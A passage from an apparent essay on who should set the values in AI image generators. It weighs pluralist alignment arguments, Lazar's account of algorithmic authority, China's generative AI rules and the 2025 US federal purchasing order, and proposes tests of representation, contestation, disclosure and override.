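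The benefits in this argument come largely from people comparing their views and challenging one another. But raters usually work alone, and a woman who notices what the men have missed may be outvoted. The Montreal workshops, where residents discussed their reactions and agreed on criteria, were much closer to what González Barman and colleagues describe than a larger crowd of isolated raters would be.

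### Who decides

A developer can recruit a diverse panel and still make every important decision alone. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, therefore separates choices about values from the question of who may legitimately make those choices. The choices include what counts as a value, whose values to measure and how to combine them. In a 2024 talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh said developers usually leave their assumptions about legitimacy implicit. The danger is "pluralistic value-washing", in which a developer advertises minor variety while a single set of values still controls the model.

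OpenAI's 2025 consultation widened the range of values under consideration but left the decisions to OpenAI. That doesn't make it a sham, but it would be wrong to call it democratic, because the participants only gave advice.

Leaving the decision to raters doesn't solve the problem either. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) criticise Anthropic's early choice to let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They think this produces inconsistent standards and fits poorly with an earlier statement that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how it defines alignment. They also note that when raters choose the less harmful of two answers, the chosen answer may still be harmful. For example, if two pictures of a village are both demeaning, choosing one doesn't count as approving of it.

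Kasirzadeh also argues that no single way of implementing pluralism is correct, and that presenting pluralism as good for everyone contradicts pluralism itself. This is somewhat persuasive. A monastery might want a generator that follows only one tradition of religious painting, and it seems odd to require variety there. But methods that let people challenge the result are still better than those that don't, because any choice of who decides may turn out to be a mistake. Kasirzadeh proposes "value cards" that would record these choices for each system, which would at least give people something specific to dispute.

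### Alignment as centralized control

In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) argue that the deeper problem is who controls the models. They draw on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that powerful institutions produce certain kinds of knowledge that make their power seem normal. Only a few organisations can afford to train the leading language models, on which many other products depend. Alignment lets these organisations decide which views from the web their models repeat and which they suppress. Peter and Devlin conclude that models harm marginalised groups because of whom developers align them with, not because alignment has failed.

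They propose fitting alignment to a particular use and community, leaving room for conflicting views, and giving participants real influence. What this requires depends on the use. They contrast a chatbot that advises voters with a character in a video game. The chatbot presumably has to treat political parties fairly, while the character may be as partisan as the story needs.

Peter and Devlin are right that consultation often gives people little power. Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution seems to have contributed one principle to a later model. They also cite research suggesting that annotators tend to judge as they think the client wants, which limits what a company gains by hiring more diverse annotators.

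Their account of the cause is less well supported. Tuning reduces variety, but some of a model's cultural leaning comes from its starting model or from example answers, and a company may pass that leaning on without meaning to promote its own outlook. Decentralization also doesn't guarantee that ordinary people gain control. Sber's researchers defined a "Russian cultural code" for their image generator, and a Qatari ministry sponsored the first version of Fanar. Both projects moved decisions away from American companies without giving them to the people whose culture the models depict.

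### Values that depend on the situation

Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024), doubt that the right people could settle on some values before training begins, as this section has assumed so far. They say that values vary between situations in three ways. People interpret the same value differently, so some hear hate speech where others hear a political opinion. People also serve the same value in different ways. Protecting the worst-off may require a bank to avoid approving loans people can't repay, and a hospital to avoid missing illnesses. Which value takes priority can change too, as when people weigh hate speech against freedom of speech. Arzberger and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to define a value exactly until the situation arises.

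Google's trouble with Gemini in 2024 fits this account well. Collecting more votes on whether to show a range of people would not have let Google learn where that principle stopped applying.

To deal with this, Arzberger and colleagues want raters to describe the situations they have in mind and models to adapt during use. But a model that adapts to each user has to infer much about them, and two people may never learn that it treated them differently. Such steering would be harder to inspect than a fixed rule. The proposal also needs a standard for judging which adaptations are good. Arzberger and colleagues give utilitarianism, the view that one should produce the greatest happiness, as an example, but adopting it for everyone would bring back Gabriel's problem of building one moral doctrine into AI.

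### Authority and the power to resist

Lazar argues that good values are not enough when someone uses AI to exercise power over others. The power must serve justified ends, but it must also follow fair procedures and belong to people with a right to use it. Lazar thinks work on alignment deals almost entirely with those ends. When an image generator refuses a prompt, its developer describes this as aligning the model with human values, but Lazar argues that the developer is also using the model to govern its users.

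*Lecture I: Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), also by Lazar, uses a thought experiment to show why this matters. Pre-Emptopolis is an imaginary online city whose software makes every forbidden act impossible. Nobody there needs laws, because nobody can disobey, but we can still ask what gave the designers the right to choose the rules. Ordinary laws have to be public to work, and people can break them openly in protest. Software can enforce rules that residents don't know about and haven't agreed to, so Lazar wants governing power to meet five conditions: those it governs can influence the rules, see how they work, expect consistent treatment, hold the rulers to account and resist.

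Preference tuning resembles Pre-Emptopolis in that a generator may never produce a certain style even though no one has announced a ban on it, and users may not notice that the style is missing. The comparison is weaker in other ways. A user who dislikes a generator can often use another one or draw by hand. Lazar also accepts that the demands of procedure and authority are strongest when the stakes are high, and the stakes are low for the lighting in a wedding picture. But a slight influence on each of many millions of people can add up to considerable power over a population, even if no individual has much to complain about.

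Lazar's requirement for authority is also very demanding. He thinks authority must come from the community that the power governs, through democratic procedures. In his view, Facebook's Oversight Board for difficult content decisions fails this test because the company set it up on its own initiative, even though its procedures seem excellent. Involving users in design is not enough either if a company keeps the final decision. Almost every project so far fails this test, including the one in Montreal, where researchers made the final choices. A generator with users in a hundred countries also has no single electorate that could authorise it. The power to resist is easier to provide, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) likewise treats the chance to have a decision reconsidered as essential to legitimate AI governance.

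### Objections to pluralism

Letting each community choose its own values avoids having a company choose for the world, but it can also let a local majority oppress a local minority. If most people in a country despise an ethnic minority, they could demand a generator that mocks it, and meeting that demand would count as respect for local culture. Gabriel rejects the idea that whoever governs a territory may decide how people there use AI, and thinks developers may need to build in limits even where a harmful practice is popular.

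Another objection is that no one can speak for a whole culture. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, warn that some pluralist proposals treat groups such as "Indigenous communities" as fixed sets of preferences. They note that a well-paid technology worker and an insecurely employed content moderator in the same country may experience AI very differently. They would give more say to the people AI puts at greatest risk instead of dividing it by identity. This approach helps when the harm is clear, as when a system regularly misclassifies certain people. It is harder to apply to a dispute about modest dress, where women on both sides could say that the other side's default harms them.

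Pluralism also needs limits that apply to everyone, such as filters against sexual images of children. A pluralist can accept a short list of such limits, though each addition leaves people less room to differ. The pluralist then has to defend the list on grounds other than pluralism, such as human rights or the prevention of serious harm.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more theoretical objection. A system may consider many values, but it must eventually take one action. Choosing that action means weighing the values against each other, breaking the tie arbitrarily or asking a person, and asking a person every time is impractical. The objection is weaker for private pictures because a generator can offer four weddings from different traditions and let the user pick, though someone still chooses the four. A city that commissions one mural has to settle on a single design.

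The last objection is that steering can be used for censorship. A user can ask what Sorensen and colleagues call a steerable model for a picture in the style of their own community, but a government or company can use the same ability to keep dissent out of everyone's pictures, so the important question is who controls the steering. In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels reports a remark by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee that different cultural zones will simply censor different things, such as criticism of the Party in China and sensitive speech about race and gender in the West. That remark overlooks the difference between a taboo that people can debate in public and a ban that also forbids debating it.

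### Four tests

None of these writers proposes the following tests as a set, but they combine the parts of the arguments that hold up best against the objections:

- Representation: did the people whom the steering affects help choose the values? They include the people in the pictures as well as the users.
- Contestation: can they challenge the values later, with a real chance of changing them?
- Disclosure: can they find out that the steering exists, what it favours and who chose it?
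- Override or exit: can a user switch the steering off, or leave for a tool that is truly different?

Representation reflects the case for diverse raters and Gabriel's concern with fairness. Contestation is needed because no panel can speak for a culture permanently, and whoever chose the panel may have chosen badly. People need disclosure to know what to contest. The option to override or exit protects people whose views were not adopted, which matters most when a majority has chosen the values.

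Most commercial generators impose something on somebody, so the tests are most useful for judging how serious the imposition is. It is more serious when steering fails several tests, reaches more people, or affects something they care about deeply. A limit can be a serious imposition and still be right, but then someone owes a justification to the people subject to it.

| Case | Representation | Contestation | Disclosure | Override or exit |
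|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal project | Good, but small | During the project | Good | Easy for a user, impossible for a finished public square |
| LAION predictor | Poor | Mainly for experts | Public but scattered | Easier for developers than for users |
| Hidden prompt rewriting | No evidence of any | Through public complaints | Poor | Often only by leaving |
| China's generative AI rules | Controlled by the government | Very limited | The rules are public, their effects mostly hidden | Very limited |
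| US purchasing order | Through elected officials | Through ordinary politics | Mainly to agencies | Partial for agency users, and no direct effect on others |

### Montreal, LAION and hidden rewriting

The Montreal project does best on representation because residents chose the criteria and judged the pictures, though few people took part. Participants could refine the criteria during the project, but the published work doesn't describe any way for a resident to demand changes to the finished model.

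Nobody has to use the Montreal generator, so today it imposes very little. It would impose more if the city used it to design a real square. If the design included stairs, a person in a wheelchair could not remove them, and residents who had never heard of the project would have to live with the result. The city would then need a public process for approving the design, regardless of what people had thought of the generator.

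The LAION predictor fails on representation because its raters came from a narrow group. It does better on contestation than a secret commercial model would, since outsiders could audit it from public records. But those records were scattered, and Stable Diffusion users had no reason to know the predictor existed.

Developers can replace the predictor in their next training run. Users have less choice, because no setting restores pictures that the generator never learned from. They can write a more detailed prompt or, if they have the skill, tune the model themselves. The predictor therefore affected many people who had never chosen to use it.

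Hidden prompt rewriting has the weakest claim to legitimacy of the three. The companies have not shown that people in Finland or Egypt helped decide what to add to their requests, and web users typically can't see or stop the additions. The quickest remedy, which is also easy, is to show users the new prompt and offer a button that restores the original. This would meet the requirements of disclosure and override without requiring the company to decide what a Finnish living room should look like.

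The outcry over Gemini shows that people can contest hidden steering if its effects are obvious enough. But public outrage is an unreliable safeguard. It works for striking mistakes and for people with large audiences, but does little about subtler effects, such as a koala that keeps appearing behind Australian politicians.

### Values that governments require

Governments have also begun to set values for generative AI. China's internet regulator published draft rules in April 2023. Gardels quotes their requirement that generated content "should embody core socialist values" and must not, for example, subvert state power or undermine national unity. The final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and kept the reference to core socialist values. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the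 public in mainland China, but not research that isn't offered to the public. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures also require providers to prevent discrimination and handle users' complaints. They appear to remain in force in late 2026.

The Chinese rules are public, so in one respect they do better on disclosure than a hidden prompt. A user still can't tell which details of a story a developer changed to comply. The rules fail most seriously on contestation, because the ban on content that threatens the political system also stops people from using these tools to argue against that system. Complaint channels may correct a provider's mistakes, but they give users no power over the values. Leaving is also difficult, because most leading foreign services are unavailable in mainland China.

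The American order is much narrower. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and objective, and to admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else, and Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes its statement that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

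The Office of Management and Budget followed with detailed instructions on 11 December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). New contracts for language models must include the principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must provide documentation and a way for users to report violations. An agency may also ask about hidden system prompts, content filters and tests for bias, and can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, although the memorandum encourages agencies to apply it to them. Agencies should also use the guidance, where practicable, when deciding what documentation to require for image generators.

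By May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) had issued an acquisition letter on applying the principles to new solicitations and orders. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

The exception for judgments that users request or can readily see fits the tests well. It lets an official ask for a persuasive essay from one political side, and it discourages steering that users can't detect. The feedback channel is more limited, because it lets users report outputs that break the principles but not challenge the principles themselves. The memorandum also doesn't require agencies to publish what vendors tell them.

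The order is less neutral than its second principle, since it names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. The memorandum is more even-handed. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that the memorandum uses "woke" only when giving the order's title. Neutrality is also hard to define for a picture. If an official asks for a picture of a group of engineers, a group of White men and a mixed group would both imply some view of what is normal. Accuracy can't determine which to show, because the engineers are imaginary.

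A government may reasonably set conditions for the tools it buys, much as a studio may tune a generator for its own illustrators. The order would come closer to imposition if companies changed their products for everyone to keep federal customers. Trump encouraged this at the signing when he invited all American companies to join in rejecting what he called "poisonous Marxism". Companies could avoid most of the problem by giving the government a separate version.

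### Where the tests conflict

Giving people a say in a model's defaults can conflict with letting users override them. Suppose disabled residents of Montreal persuade the model's developers to make step-free entrances the default. If architects can turn the default off, the residents may gain little. If they can't, the tool is useless to an architect who needs to draw an existing staircase. A rule against inaccessible entrances, applied when a building is approved, would probably protect the residents better, and it wouldn't have to restrict every sketch.

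This problem is harder when the pictures depict people other than the user. Users can stop using a generator they dislike, but a Roma family can't opt out of the pictures that other people make of Roma families. A user who overrides the steering may produce a caricature that the people depicted had asked the developer to prevent. The user's freedom seems more important when the picture is private and the insult is mild, but the people depicted have the stronger claim when the picture could incite violence or appears to show a real person in a sexual situation.

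Disclosure can weaken a justified limit, because a full description of a filter helps people get around it. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing what the filter forbids and who decided, while showing the technical details only to independent auditors. Openness to challenge can also let an organised group dominate a public consultation, as group N could have done by misreporting its votes on the mural. People with the least time and money may then have less influence than a carefully chosen panel would have given them.

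The writing experiments suggest that letting users turn off or change a default is not an adequate substitute for representation. Participants were free to ignore or rewrite the AI's text, but many kept much of it, so the choice of default matters even when users can override it with one click.
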